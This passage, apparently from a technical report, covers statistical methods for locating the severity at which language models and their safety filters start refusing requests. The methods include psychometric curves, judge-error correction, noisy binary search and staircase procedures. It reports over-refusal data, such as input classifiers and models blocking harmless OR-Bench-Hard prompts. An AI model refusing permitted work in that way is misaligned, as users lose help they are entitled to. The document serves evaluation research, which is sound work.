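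Ten identical replies to an item at temperature 0 contain about as much information as one, so counting them as ten trials overstates the evidence. Identical replies can also occur at default settings. In Jordan's main experiment, 23.3% of pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol replies to the same conversation setup were identical, compared with under 0.7% for most other models. New items are usually a better use of queries than further repeats.

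### Sharp switches and gradual curves

A curve fitted to many items can rise gradually even if the model switches abruptly on each one. Suppose a ladder has many versions of each birthday joke, and the model's threshold differs slightly between versions. Let the model refuse item i with probability Φ((x − aᵢ)/s), where aᵢ is the item's threshold, Φ is the cumulative normal curve, and s is the scale for a single item. Suppose the item thresholds are normally distributed with mean a and standard deviation t.

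The pooled curve follows from adding two independent sources of variation. The model refuses when x plus a random disturbance with standard deviation s exceeds aᵢ, and aᵢ varies with standard deviation t. The variances add, so the refusal rate over all items is

P(refuse | x) = Φ((x − a)/√(s² + t²))

With s = 0.3 and t = 1.0, the pooled scale is √1.09, or about 1.04. Swapping the two values gives the same pooled curve, but the model behaves very differently on individual items.

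| At the pooled threshold | s = 0.3, t = 1.0 | s = 1.0, t = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall refusal rate | 50% | 50% |
| Items refused 40 to 60% of the time | 6% | 60% |
| Items refused 10 to 90% of the time | 30% | nearly all |
| Two replies to one item get the same label | 87% | 53% |

In the first column, most items get the same response nearly every time, and the pooled rate is 50% because about half of them are on each side of the threshold. In the second, the model refuses most items about half the time. A tester needs at least two replies per item to distinguish these cases. If 40 items at the threshold are sent twice each, about 35 pairs of labels should match in the first case and about 21 in the second.

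The first column would explain why Gondil found almost no requests with a refusal rate near 50%, but so would a shortage of data. The study has 3,754 data points, only about three per request for each model. A request with a true refusal rate of 50% will still get three matching labels a quarter of the time.

Larsen collected 20 replies per request and found that, for 7.9% of requests, the most common label covered only 40 to 60% of the replies. Some of those requests varied mainly between partial and full answers, so fewer than 7.9% were evenly split between refusal and compliance. Together with Jordan's repeats, this suggests that models respond consistently to most items and inconsistently to a small but real minority. These studies did not measure s and t on a severity ladder, so the values in the table are only illustrations. A large t widens the error margin on any threshold estimated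 from a few items.

### What counts as a refusal

Suppose someone asks for the rung 8 birthday speech, and the model writes a gentle toast without mentioning that it has toned anything down. Different studies would label this reply differently. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal only if it explicitly says the model won't or can't do something, so a safer alternative offered without a "no" doesn't qualify. Larsen's definition of refusal includes redirecting the user for safety reasons. Jordan's judges would probably call the toast partial, because it waters down the request and leaves out its core. If the model had offered to plan the party instead, they would have called that a refusal, since it is a different task.

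Partial answers are common enough to move a threshold a long way. Weidener and colleagues sorted replies into five classes, from full compliance to no usable response. Nine of the 18 frontier models they tested refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts but gave partial answers to at least 10% of them, a pattern the team calls "hedge-but-help". Gemini 3.1 Pro, the clearest example, refused 17.0% of the time, directly or by deflecting, and gave partial answers 64.3% of the time. Its threshold is above the dual-use tier if only refusals count, but below it if partial answers are included, which raises the rate to 81.3%.

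Counting every partial answer as a refusal would be a mistake. The nine models gave 540 partial answers to dual-use prompts, and the judges attributed only 32.4% of them to safety, misuse or biosecurity concerns. Other possible reasons included missing information and limits on what the model could do. For example, a model may leave out half of a protein-design protocol because it doesn't know the rest.

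The definition of refusal can also reverse a ranking. Gondil had models predict whether they would refuse, and scored the predictions under two definitions. When partial refusals counted as refusals, GPT-5.2 predicted 88.9% of its own behaviour correctly and Llama 3.1 405B 80.0%. When only full refusals counted, Llama was ahead, with 79.7% to GPT-5.2's 56.8%. Llama's score hardly changed because it tended either to refuse a request completely or to help with all of it, while GPT-5.2 and the Claude models often declined one part and helped with another. These scores measure self-prediction, but a refusal threshold depends on the same labels.

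Some developers now train models to give such mixed replies. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a method that rewards helpfulness and penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity, instead of teaching the model to sort requests into acceptable and unacceptable. GPT-5 gave fewer flat refusals than the earlier model o3, and more safe redirections and partial answers without actionable detail. As requests to such a model become more severe, its answers may lose detail long before it refuses outright, so a curve of explicit refusals could stay low while the model withholds most of what the user wanted.

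It is probably best to keep three labels and report two thresholds. One is the severity at which half the replies withhold something for safety reasons, and the other is the severity at which half are full refusals. Both are estimated from the same replies, so the second needs no extra queries, although a search aimed at one will usually measure the other less precisely.

### Refusals from a filter

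A refusal may not come from the model. Jordan distinguishes three layers: an input classifier that stops a request before or during generation, a refusal that the model writes, and a filter that checks the output afterwards. For Claude Opus 5, the classifier stopped about as many screening prompts as the model refused, and 517 of its 794 stops were on prompts that their benchmarks label harmless. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, the classifier stopped 17.4% and the model refused another 6.2%, so almost three quarters of the apparent over-refusal came from the classifier.

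Other services had far fewer stops. GPT-5.6 Sol had 146 and the two Gemini models had 38 and 19, while the input classifiers stopped nothing for Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5 mini. The output filters acted on only a few replies. Jordan could tell the layers apart because the providers' interfaces return error codes and stop reasons along with the text.

If the input classifier stops a share b of requests on a rung, and the model refuses a share r of those that get through, then the service as a whole refuses

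b + (1 − b)r

With b and r both at 30%, the total is 51%, so the service has reached its threshold on a rung where neither the classifier nor the model has reached its own. Testers who want to study the model should record the layers separately. Weidener and colleagues counted content-filtered replies as direct refusals, so their rates describe the whole service. They also found that 99.8% of the Claude models' refusals carried the same reason, "safety policy", which they see as a sign that the models use a few standard refusal templates. If a filter or a fixed template produced those refusals, that could also explain why the two Opus models were so consistent.

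Technical failures can look like refusals too. Some models reason before they answer, and a tight token limit may cut them off before they write anything visible. Jordan found that GPT-5.6 Sol needed a limit of at least 1,024 tokens and GPT-5 mini at least 2,048. A tester who labels empty replies as refusals would record a high refusal rate at every level of severity. The judge can also fail, because a provider's filter may block it from reading a harmful reply. Jordan retried with shorter excerpts when this happened, and only 2 of 32,400 verdicts in the main experiment were missing.

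### How judge errors move the threshold

Suppose the judge labels a share f of answers as refusals and a share m of refusals as answers. If the model's true refusal rate is p, the recorded rate is

f + (1 − f − m)p

This has the same form as the psychometric function. If p rises from 0 at the mildest end to 1 at the most severe, the judge's errors alone produce a guess rate of f and a lapse rate of m.

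With f = 2% and m = 10%, the recorded rate reaches 50% when 0.02 + 0.88p = 0.5, which gives a true refusal rate of p = 54.5%. On a logistic curve, that point is ln(0.545/0.455) = 0.18 scale units above the true threshold. With s = 0.8 rungs, the shift is about 0.15 rungs, too small to matter in most tests.

Real judges can do much worse. Larsen had both Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B label about 35,000 replies from two of the models. The judges agreed on 89.1% of them, but most of the replies were clear refusals. Of the 6,869 replies that Claude labeled full or partial answers, the Llama judge labeled 2,520 (37%) refusals. If Claude was right in every case, the Llama judge has f = 37% and m = 0.7%. It would then record a 50% refusal rate at the point where the model actually refuses 21% of the time, which is 1.3 scale units below the true threshold. If the Llama judge was right instead,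 Claude has f = 4.5% and m = 8.3%, and its threshold would be only 0.09 scale units too high. Larsen had no human labels to show which judge was better.

Jordan had one author's labels for 100 replies, chosen mostly because they looked hard to judge. The two model judges agreed on 89 of these replies, and their shared verdict matched the author's label on 81 of those. In 7 of the 8 mismatches, the judges recorded a refusal or partial answer where the author saw compliance. This gives f = 24% and m = 2% on these difficult replies. An ordinary sample would contain fewer difficult replies and probably fewer errors, but replies near a threshold may well resemble the difficult ones.

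Matching phrases such as "I can't help" takes less compute than using a judge model, but its errors vary between models. On Jordan's screening prompts, phrase matching put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8%, while the judges put it at 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal phrase and then answered. For Opus 5, phrase matching gave 7.0% and the judges gave 11.5%, because Opus refused in a more conversational way. A comparison based on phrase matching would therefore exaggerate the gap between the two models.

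Using several judges helps only if they make different errors, and the rule for settling disagreements can hide disagreement about whether the model refused. Weidener and colleagues used three judges and took the most restrictive label when all three disagreed. They report that the final label was some kind of refusal or non-response in 256 of 257 such cases, and conclude that the judges were disagreeing only about the type of refusal. But only two of the five classes are forms of compliance, so three different labels must include at least one refusal or non-response, and taking the most restrictive label then produces that result. The result therefore doesn't show that the judges agreed on whether the model had refused. These cases were only 2% of the total, so they have little effect on the overall refusal rates, but the effect could be larger in a test that sends mostly borderline requests.

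Fitting g and l to the data corrects for a judge's errors only if f and m are the same at every level of severity. In practice judges make more mistakes on hedged and partial replies, which are probably most common near the threshold. The ends of the curve may then look perfect while the middle is wrong. A better approach is to have people label a sample of replies from the rungs around the threshold, estimate f and m there, and solve for the true rate:

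p = (recorded rate − f)/(1 − f − m)

Epidemiologists use the same correction for imperfect diagnostic tests. The labelled sample has to be fairly large, because uncertainty in f and m carries over to the threshold estimate. With 50 true answers and an f of about 10%, the 95% margin of error on f is roughly 8 percentage points.

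## Why does plain bisection fail, and what repairs it?

After allowing for the judge's errors, the tester still has to choose which rungs to query. Bisection uses the fewest queries. On a ladder of 64 rungs, which is longer than most real ones but keeps the arithmetic simple, the tester first sends a request from rung 32. If the model refuses, the tester concludes that refusals start at rung 32 or below and discards rungs 33 to 64. If the model answers, the tester discards rungs 1 to 32. The tester then queries the middle of the remaining rungs and repeats the process until only one rung is left, which takes six queries in total. A grid with 20 trials on every rung would take 1,280 queries.

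This works perfectly if the model answers everything below some rung and refuses everything from there up. Suppose instead that the refusal rate follows a logistic curve with its threshold at rung 40 and a scale of 4 rungs. At rung 32 the model refuses with probability 1/(1 + e²), or 0.119, and at rung 48 it answers with the same probability. The tester loses the true threshold if the model refuses at rung 32, or if it answers at both 32 and 48. The chance of this is

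0.119 + 0.881 × 0.119 = 0.224

So about 22% of runs discard the threshold within two queries, and they can't return to it.

The tester cannot tell from the replies when this happens. After an unlucky refusal at rung 32, there is a 78% chance that the model answers the next five queries, at rungs 16, 24, 28, 30 and 31. The run then ends at rung 32, which is consistent with all six replies. Any six replies fit exactly one rung, so plain bisection can never produce a contradiction. On this curve, only about 63% of runs end within four rungs of the threshold.

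A steep curve reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If a model switches abruptly at rung 40 but has a guess rate of 2% and a lapse rate of 4%, about 15% of runs end on the wrong rung. Early mistakes matter most because they discard the most rungs.

### Repeating each query

The obvious repair is to send several requests from each rung tested and use the majority result. With five replies per rung, the chance of excluding the threshold from the search range in the first two steps falls from 22% to 3%, and about 90% of runs end within four rungs of the threshold. The search takes 30 queries.

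Majority voting becomes a problem when the tester wants every majority to be reliable. The table shows how many replies are needed for the majority to be right 95% of the time.

| Rung | Refusal rate | Replies needed |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 88% | 3 |
| 44 | 73% | 11 |
| 42 | 62% | about 45 |
| 41 | 56% | about 175 |
| 40 | 50% | no number is enough |

After m replies, the expected lead of the majority is proportional to m, while the random variation in that lead is proportional to √m. If p is the refusal rate, the number of replies needed is therefore roughly

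2.7 · p(1 − p)/(p − ½)²

Close to the threshold, a logistic curve rises by about 1/(4s) per rung, so the number of replies needed is about 11s²/(x − a)². Halving the distance to the threshold quadruples that number. Because bisection moves towards the threshold, its later steps can need far more replies than its first ones.

Most of those repeat queries are unnecessary. A wrong majority at rung 41 will usually leave the final estimate within a rung or two of the threshold, while a wrong majority at rung 32 leaves it at least eight rungs away. A sensible search would therefore allow mistakes near the threshold and guard against them elsewhere.

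### The theory of noisy binary search

Computer scientists call this problem noisy binary search. Gretta and Price (2023), in *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities*, trace one version to Burnashev and Zigangirov, who in 1974 assumed that a reply points the wrong way with the same probability r at every rung. For refusals, this describes a model that switches abruptly between complying and refusing, with guess and lapse rates both equal to r.

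The cost depends on how much information each reply carries. One bit is the information in the answer to a fair yes-or-no question, so picking one rung out of 64 takes six bits. A reply with error rate r carries at most

C = 1 + r·log₂ r + (1 − r)·log₂(1 − r)

bits. With n rungs and an acceptable failure probability δ, Burnashev and Zigangirov's method needs on average no more than

(log₂ n + log₂(1/δ) + log₂((1 − r)/r))/C

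queries. With 64 rungs, r = 0.119 and δ = 0.05, C is 0.47 and the total is about 28.

Real refusals rarely have a fixed error rate. *The Bayesian Learner is Optimal for Noisy Binary Search*, which rediscovered essentially the same method, gives eye tests as an everyday example, but people surely misread letters at the limit of their sight more often than large ones. Gretta and Price make the same point about finding the dose that kills half a population, where the error probability "skyrockets close to the true answer".

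*Noisy binary search and its applications* (Karp and Kleinberg, 2007) replaces the fixed error rate with a row of biased coins, sorted so that each is at least as likely to land heads as the one before. The searcher knows the order but not the probabilities, and tries to find where they cross a target τ. In a refusal test, each coin is a rung, heads is a refusal, and τ is usually one half. The model assumes only that the probability of refusal never falls from one rung to the next, so the curve need not be logistic.

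They also relaxed the goal, so the search succeeds if it finds two neighbouring rungs whose refusal rates span or touch the range from τ − ε to τ + ε. If a model refuses 5% of requests on rung 12 and 95% on rung 13, that pair counts as correct even though neither rate is near 50%.

Karp and Kleinberg proved that the search needs on the order of (log n)/ε² coin flips. Their proof that no method can do much better uses a ladder where refusal rates are slightly below one half up to some rung and slightly above one half after it. Each reply then provides on the order of ε² bits of information, and identifying one rung out of n takes on the order of log n bits.

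Bisection with majorities comes close to this but wastes some queries. If each of six majorities has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 26%. Each comparison therefore has to be more reliable as the ladder gets longer, which multiplies the number of queries by log log n.

One of their two methods avoids the extra factor by allowing the search to go back. Before each new step, it flips the coin at each end of the current range twice. If both flips at one end contradict the range, the search returns to the previous, wider range. After the unlucky refusal at rung 32, the tester would query that rung twice more. The model would have a 78% chance of answering both times, which would restore the discarded half.

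The method is elegant but needs far too many flips to be practical. On 1,000 coins with ε = 0.1, Gretta and Price found that it needed more than 2.9 million flips, while the other methods they tested needed fewer than 6,000. Karp and Kleinberg's second method, which keeps a weight for every position, also did worse than simple repetition.

Gretta and Price's method reduces the leading term to (log₂ n)/C, which is the best possible. C is now the information one reply gives when every refusal rate on the ladder is either τ − ε or τ + ε. For τ = ½ and small ε, this term is about (ln n)/(2ε²).

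For refusals, ε is a tolerance in the refusal rate, not in rungs. With ε = 0.1, the tester accepts any point on the ladder where the model refuses between 40% and 60% of the time. The number of rungs in this range depends on the slope of the refusal curve. On a logistic curve with scale s, the range extends s·ln((½ + ε)/(½ − ε)) rungs on either side of the threshold.

| ε | Accepted refusal rates | Distance from threshold when s = 4 | Leading term for 64 rungs |
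|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30 to 70% | 3.4 rungs | 51 queries |
| 0.1 | 40 to 60% | 1.6 rungs | 207 queries |
| 0.05 | 45 to 55% | 0.8 rungs | 830 queries |

These numbers are for the worst case, which at ε = 0.1 is a model that refuses 40% of requests on every rung below the threshold and 60% on every rung above it. A logistic curve is easier to search because replies from rungs far from the threshold are much more informative. Gretta and Price's method does not use this extra information, and they list doing so as an open problem. In their tests, the method needed fewer flips than repetition only on lists of more than about 1,000 coins. At a billion coins, repetition needed 2.3 times as many flips.

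A refusal tester with 10 or 64 rungs therefore has little reason to use these algorithms, but the bound is still a useful guide to what determines the number of queries. Doubling the ladder from 64 to 128 rungs increases the leading term by only a sixth, while halving ε to get a more precise refusal rate quadruples it.

The same reasoning applies to a threshold at another percentage. The leading term is proportional to τ(1 − τ)/ε², so for the same small ε, finding where a model refuses 90% of the time takes about a third as many queries as finding the 50% point. But a logistic curve is flatter at 90% than at 50%, so the same ε covers more rungs. To locate the 90% point to within the same number of rungs as the 50% point, a tester needs almost three times as many queries.

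### Probabilistic bisection

Plain bisection fails because it treats one reply as proof. The probabilistic bisection algorithm treats each reply as evidence and never rules out a rung completely. Frazier, Henderson and Waeber (2016), in *Probabilistic bisection converges almost as quickly as stochastic approximation*, describe it for a point on a continuous line, and it adapts easily to a ladder:

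1. Give every rung a weight, which is the probability that the threshold is there. With no prior information, each of 64 rungs gets 1/64.
2. Find the median, the rung that splits the total weight in half, and send a request from it.
3. If the model refuses, multiply the weights of that rung and all lower ones by 2p, and the weights of all higher rungs by 2(1 − p). If the model answers, swap the two factors. Here p is the assumed probability that a reply points the right way.
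4. Repeat from step 2, and report the final median as the estimate.

The factors of 2 keep the total weight at 1 when exactly half of it is on each side. If no rung splits the weight evenly, the tester can query the one that comes closest and then rescale the weights to sum to 1.

The model again has its threshold at rung 40, and the tester assumes p = 2/3, so the two factors are 4/3 and 2/3. The search starts with the same unlucky refusal at rung 32 that makes plain bisection fail.

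| | Rungs 1–24 | Rungs 25–30 | Rungs 31–32 | Rungs 33–64 | Next query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 37.5% | 9.4% | 3.1% | 50.0% | 32 |
| Refusal at 32 | 50.0% | 12.5% | 4.2% | 33.3% | 24 |
| Answer at 24 | 33.3% | 16.7% | 5.6% | 44.4% | 30 |
| Answer at 30 | 22.2% | 11.1% | 7.4% | 59.3% | 37 |

The refusal cuts the weight of the upper half to a third but doesn't remove it. The model then answers at rungs 24 and 30, where it would answer 98% and 92% of the time, and each answer moves weight back toward higher rungs. After three replies the upper half again has most of the weight, and the next query is only three rungs below the true threshold.

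Querying the median reduces uncertainty the most at each step when errors are equally likely in both directions, according to *Near-Optimal Target Learning With Stochastic Binary Signals*. If the error rate is also fixed and known, the estimate converges geometrically, so its error shrinks by a roughly constant factor per query, as in noiseless bisection. Frazier and colleagues credit the proof to earlier work. *Probabilistic Bisection Algorithm Provably Achieves Exponential Convergence* (2026) gives a new proof that tracks the queries and shows that they move back and forth across the true value while steadily getting closer.

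### When accuracy depends on distance

When the refusal curve is gradual, no single value of p is right for every rung. A reply correctly indicates which side of the threshold the rung is on 88% of the time at rung 32, but only 56% of the time at rung 41. A tester who assumes 88% throughout will multiply the odds by 7.4 after every reply. At rungs very close to 40, the model will answer three times in a row about one time in eight, and those answers will shift the tester's odds by a factor of about 400 towards a higher threshold.

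The estimate often recovers because it soon drifts to rungs where the replies are informative again, but the stated uncertainty does not recover. With p = 0.88, each query at the median removes 0.47 bits of uncertainty on average if the assumption is correct, and just as much if the replies are coin flips, because the update uses the same p however inconsistent the replies are. After ten queries, the weights on a 64-rung ladder will be about as concentrated as if they were spread evenly over two or three rungs.

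Ten replies can't justify that much confidence. Even if the tester knows the slope and every request is exactly at the threshold, the standard error of a logistic threshold is about 2s/√n after n replies. With s = 4 and n = 10, this is 2.5 rungs, so a 95% interval should be about ten rungs wide. Choosing a smaller p only delays the problem, because the belief still narrows geometrically while the true error shrinks only as 1/√n.

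The repair that Frazier and colleagues propose is to repeat the query at each median until the direction is clear. The tester keeps a running count of refusals minus answers on that rung, and stops after m replies if the count, ignoring its sign, reaches

√(2m(ln(m + 1) − ln γ))

The update then treats the verdict as a single reply. The verdict is correct with probability at least 1 − γ/2 on any rung where the refusal rate isn't exactly one half, so the tester can safely use a constant p just below that value.

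As with majority voting, the number of replies needed grows sharply near the threshold. With γ = 0.2, which gives verdicts that are at least 90% reliable, the test needs eight replies even if they all agree. On the example curve, it would typically take about 15 replies at rung 32, 50 at rung 44 and 1,100 at rung 41. The estimate converges geometrically in the number of rungs tested, but in the number of queries it converges slightly more slowly than the square-root rate, at which halving the error takes four times as many queries.

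In return, the method's final weights yield confidence intervals that are valid after any number of queries. But if the refusal rate on a rung is exactly one half, the test may never stop. Frazier and colleagues consider this very unlikely on a continuous line, but a ladder has few rungs, and the refusal rate on one of them can easily be close to 50%. A practical tester would cap the number of replies and treat an undecided rung as close enough to the threshold, which brings back the tolerance ε.

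Another approach is to estimate the accuracy during the search. *Generalized Probabilistic Bisection for Stochastic Root-Finding* (2017) sends a batch of queries to each point and uses the replies to estimate p there, for example as the share of replies in the majority. That estimate is too optimistic for small batches. If a model refuses exactly half the time, the majority share among five replies averages 69%, so pure noise looks like weak evidence. The paper also tries Bayesian estimates of p. A follow-up, *Probabilistic Bisection with Spatial Metamodels* (2018), models how accuracy varies with location, so that replies at one point help estimate accuracy at others.

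The psychometric function already gives refusal testers a model of this kind. After a refusal at rung 32, a constant p reduces the weights of rungs 33 and 64 by the same factor. But with s = 4, a model whose threshold is at rung 33 would refuse at rung 32 about 44% of the time, compared with about 0.03% for a model whose threshold is at rung 64. Multiplying each rung's weight by the probability of the actual reply accounts correctly for distance from the threshold and needs no repeated queries, provided that s is known. Bayesian methods that estimate the slope as well as the threshold remove that condition. The weights are still valid only if replies are independent and come from one fixed curve, so each query should start a fresh conversation.

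### Calibrating steering strength

Probabilistic bisection has already been useful in language model research, though for a different kind of threshold. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) used activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to a model's internal activity as it writes, to push five open models towards irrelevant topics, such as cooking terms during a question about organising closets. They wanted to see whether a model would interrupt itself and return to the question.

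Weak steering had little effect and strong steering produced incoherent text. The right strength also differed between directions, so the team used probabilistic bisection to calibrate each one separately, looking for the strength at which a model's first attempt at an answer scored 30 out of 100 on average. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave the scores, which were noisy and tended to be either low or high.

The calibration seems to have worked reasonably well. Across 4,877 steered replies from Llama-3.3-70B, first attempts scored 26.3 on average, close to the target, although the average could hide larger errors for individual directions. Calibrating each direction separately also appears to have mattered. The model restarted its answer in 7.4% of replies in the main experiment, but in at most 2.7% when the team applied the same strength to every direction. McKenzie and colleagues say this is because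 a uniform strength is too much for some directions and too little for others.

An average score is a harder target than a refusal rate of one half, especially when scores form two clusters. Suppose every reply scores either 0 or 90. The average is 30 when one reply in three scores 90. A search that records only whether each score is above 30, and looks for an even split, will settle where the average is 45. To find an average of 30, it must aim for one high score in three or use the scores themselves. *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics* (2025) adds that reducing a noisy number to a yes or no loses information. A refusal tester faces the same choice if its judge scores from 0 to 100 how much of a request the model withheld, because the rung where the average score is 50 may not be the rung where half the scores are above 50.

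## How do staircase methods find the threshold?

A staircase chooses each request using only the current rung and the latest reply, whereas probabilistic bisection updates a weight for every rung after every reply. If the model refuses, the next request is one rung lower, and if it answers, the next request is one rung higher. Wilfrid Dixon and Alexander Mood published a statistical analysis of this up-and-down rule in 1948, for tests of explosives. The rule never excludes a rung, so a stray reply usually wastes about two queries, one in the wrong direction and one to come back.

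### Why the rule settles at 50%

Let p be the refusal rate on the current rung. The staircase moves up one rung with probability 1 − p and down one rung with probability p, so the average move is

(1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p

rungs. On the gentler birthday-joke curve, which has its threshold at rung 6 and s = 0.8, the model refuses 9% of the time at rung 4, so the average move there is 0.82 rungs up. At rung 8 it refuses 89% of the time, and the average move is 0.78 rungs down. The average move is zero only where p is one half, so the staircase drifts towards the threshold from both sides. Levitt (1971), in *Transformed Up-Down Methods in Psychoacoustics*, points out that this requires only a refusal rate that rises with severity.

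The staircase keeps moving between rungs, but we can calculate the share of trials it puts on each one. In the long run it must move from rung 6 to rung 7 as often as it moves back, so the share of trials on rung 6 times the answer rate there equals the share on rung 7 times the refusal rate there. If we apply this to every pair of neighbouring rungs and ignore g and l, we get 38% of the trials on rung 6, about 25% on each of rungs 5 and 7, and 6% on each of rungs 4 and 8. A plain grid puts only 30% of its trials on rungs 5 to 7.

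If the slope is known, a grid would need about 2.4 times as many queries as a settled staircase to reach the same precision on this curve, and 4.8 times as many on the steep curve with s = 0.2. *Staircase bioassay* (1991) gives a similar figure for animal experiments, where up-and-down trials can need as few as a fifth of the subjects of a design with preset levels.

### A run of 14 trials

Moving one rung at a time is slow on a long ladder. On the 64-rung ladder, with the threshold at rung 40 and s = 4, a one-rung staircase starting from rung 32 needs about 18 queries on average just to reach rung 40. Testers therefore begin with large steps and shrink them after a set number of reversals, which are the trials where the staircase changes direction.

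The run below starts at rung 32 with steps of 8 rungs. The step halves to 4 at the second reversal and to 2 at the fourth, and the run stops at the sixth. R is a refusal, A is an answer, and an asterisk marks a reversal.

| Trial | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rung | 32 | 24 | 32 | 40 | 48 | 44 | 40 | 44 | 42 | 40 | 38 | 40 | 42 | 44 |
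| Reply | R | A* | A | A | R* | R | A* | R* | R | R | A* | A | A | R* |

The run starts with the same unlucky refusal that makes plain bisection fail, but the model then answers twice, and the run is back at rung 40 by the fourth trial.

The usual estimate is the average of the later reversals, which here are at rungs 38 and 44 and average 41. Kaernbach (2009), in *Re: Usual settings for the transformed up-down procedure*, a reply on a mailing list for hearing researchers, prefers to average every rung after the fourth reversal, including the rung that would have come next. Those rungs are 42, 40, 38, 40, 42, 44 and the unsent 42, and they average 41.1. All six reversals average 39.7, which happens to be closer to the true threshold, but the reversal at rung 24 occurred only because of the unlucky first reply. An error of one rung is better than we should expect from 14 replies, since even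 ideally placed queries give a standard error of about 2 rungs.

Levitt recommends at least six or eight reversals, and Kaernbach uses 12 to 16, always an even number so that the high and low turning points balance. *PSYCHOACOUSTICS*, a paper on a software toolbox for hearing tests, describes common laboratory practice as four reversals with a large step, then 8 to 12 with a smaller one. Many testers also cap the number of trials. On the gentler birthday-joke curve, about 62% of trials are reversals once the staircase has settled, so 12 reversals take about 19 queries.

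### How large should the steps be?

In theory, the step should shrink on every trial. For a logistic curve, the best long-run step on trial n is 2s/n, so with s = 4 the steps would be 8, 4, 2.7, 2 and so on. This schedule, due to Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro, eventually reaches the same standard error as placing every query at the threshold.

The tester has to guess s, and guessing too low is much worse than guessing too high. If the steps are k times the best size, the long-run variance is k²/(2k − 1) times its minimum. Steps twice the best size raise the variance by a third, which is the 25% loss of efficiency that Levitt reports. As k falls to one half, the formula goes to infinity. With steps that small, which Levitt calls "disastrous", the staircase slows down before it gets near the threshold.

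*Small-sample characterization of stochastic approximation staircases in forced-choice adaptive threshold estimation* found in simulations of small experiments that shrinking steps did better than fixed ones, provided the run started well above the threshold with a large step. On a ladder the step can't go below one rung, so two or three halvings are enough. Kaernbach gives another reason to stop shrinking the steps: very small ones can't follow a person's threshold as it drifts during a test. A commercial model could also change during a long test if the provider updates it.

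### Targets other than 50%

Evaluators may want the severity at which a model starts to refuse a fifth or a third of requests if they are worried about over-refusal, or most requests if they are worried about harmful compliance. Levitt's transformed rules find such points by requiring several replies of the same kind in a row, all refusals or all compliances, before changing the severity in one direction.

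Suppose the staircase moves down only after two refusals in a row on the same rung, but moves up after any answer. The chance that a visit to a rung ends in a move down is p², and the chance that it ends in a move up is

(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 1 − p²

If a staircase moves down only after two refusals in a row and moves up after any answer, it targets the level where the two moves are equally likely. This happens when p² = 0.5, where p is the probability of refusal, so p ≈ 0.707. Requiring three refusals gives p³ = 0.5 and p ≈ 0.794. If the staircase instead requires two or three answers in a row before moving up, and moves down after any refusal, the targets are p ≈ 0.293 and p ≈ 0.206.

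| Move down after | Move up after | Refusal rate | Answer rate | Position on a logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 refusal | 3 answers | 20.6% | 79.4% | a − 1.35s |
| 1 refusal | 2 answers | 29.3% | 70.7% | a − 0.88s |
| 1 refusal | 1 answer | 50% | 50% | a |
| 2 refusals | 1 answer | 70.7% | 29.3% | a + 0.88s |
| 3 refusals | 1 answer | 79.4% | 20.6% | a + 1.35s |
| 4 refusals | 1 answer | 84.1% | 15.9% | a + 1.66s |

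Staircase methods are impractical for extreme targets. Finding the point where a model refuses 99% of requests would require 69 refusals in a row before each move down.

These rules also can't target 75%, for example. Kaernbach (1991), in *Simple adaptive testing with the weighted up-down method*, proposed moving after every reply but using steps of different sizes. If the staircase moves up U rungs after an answer and down D rungs after a refusal, the average move is zero when

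(1 − p)U = pD, so p = U/(U + D)

Stepping three rungs up and one rung down targets the 75% point. (The published equation has the two step sizes swapped, as Kaernbach later confirmed.) In simulations with 10,000 runs per condition, the weighted rule had about 5% less error than the two-in-a-row rule for the same number of trials, or needed about 10% fewer trials for the same error. The rule worked best in those simulations when the average of the up and down step sizes was a little under half of s.

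On a short ladder, a three-rung step is usually far larger than that. If the model switches sharply at rung 6, with s = 0.2, its 75% point is at rung 6.2. But a staircase that moves three rungs up and one down keeps jumping to rungs 8 and 9, and averages 7.0. One alternative is to move up one rung after every answer, and down one rung after a refusal with a probability of one in three. This also targets 75%, and its long-run average on the same curve is 6.5. Kaernbach expects the extra randomness to make the method somewhat less efficient, but suggests it for cases where fractional steps are hard to produce.

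### Running a staircase on a language model

Each trial should start a fresh conversation. *MacBehaviour* (2024) describes software for language model experiments that can instead put many trials, such as 32, into one conversation. In a staircase run that way, the model's context would include its earlier refusals. Because those refusals also determine the next rung, any effect they had on later responses would influence which rungs are tested.

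The tester must also decide whether to repeat one item on each rung or draw a new one each time. Repeating items measures the threshold for only one series of wordings, and at temperature 0 the repeats add almost no evidence. The staircase could then alternate between rungs 5 and 6 forever, and twenty reversals would provide no more information than two replies.

Drawing new items at random avoids this, and the staircase then estimates the threshold of the pooled curve. But it needs many items near the threshold. In a 40-trial run on the gentler birthday-joke curve, about 15 trials would fall on rung 6 and about 10 on each of its neighbours, so ten items per rung would not be enough.

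The simple rule uses only the order of the rungs, so uneven spacing between them doesn't affect the direction of the moves. It does affect the average, as it would any fitted threshold, so it is safer to report the average together with the two requests on either side of it.

Several staircases can run at once, with the tester choosing at random which one gets the next trial. Psychologists do this mainly so that people can't guess the rule, which isn't a concern when each trial is a new conversation. With language models, this is useful because any change in the service during the test affects all the staircases alike. If one staircase starts near the bottom of the ladder and another near the top, the tester can also check that both have run long enough by seeing whether they agree. *Perceptually-Guided Adjusted Teleporting* (2026) used such a pair in a virtual-reality experiment and stopped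 when each had made five reversals.

Levitt also describes a way to test whether replies are independent. The tester runs two identical staircases together, taking the next trial from one after a refusal and from the other after an answer. In a hearing test with one listener, the two curves were about 1 decibel apart at the 50% level. If each trial starts a fresh conversation, the two thresholds should match apart from sampling error. A clear gap would suggest that something carries over between conversations, such as a memory feature left on by mistake.

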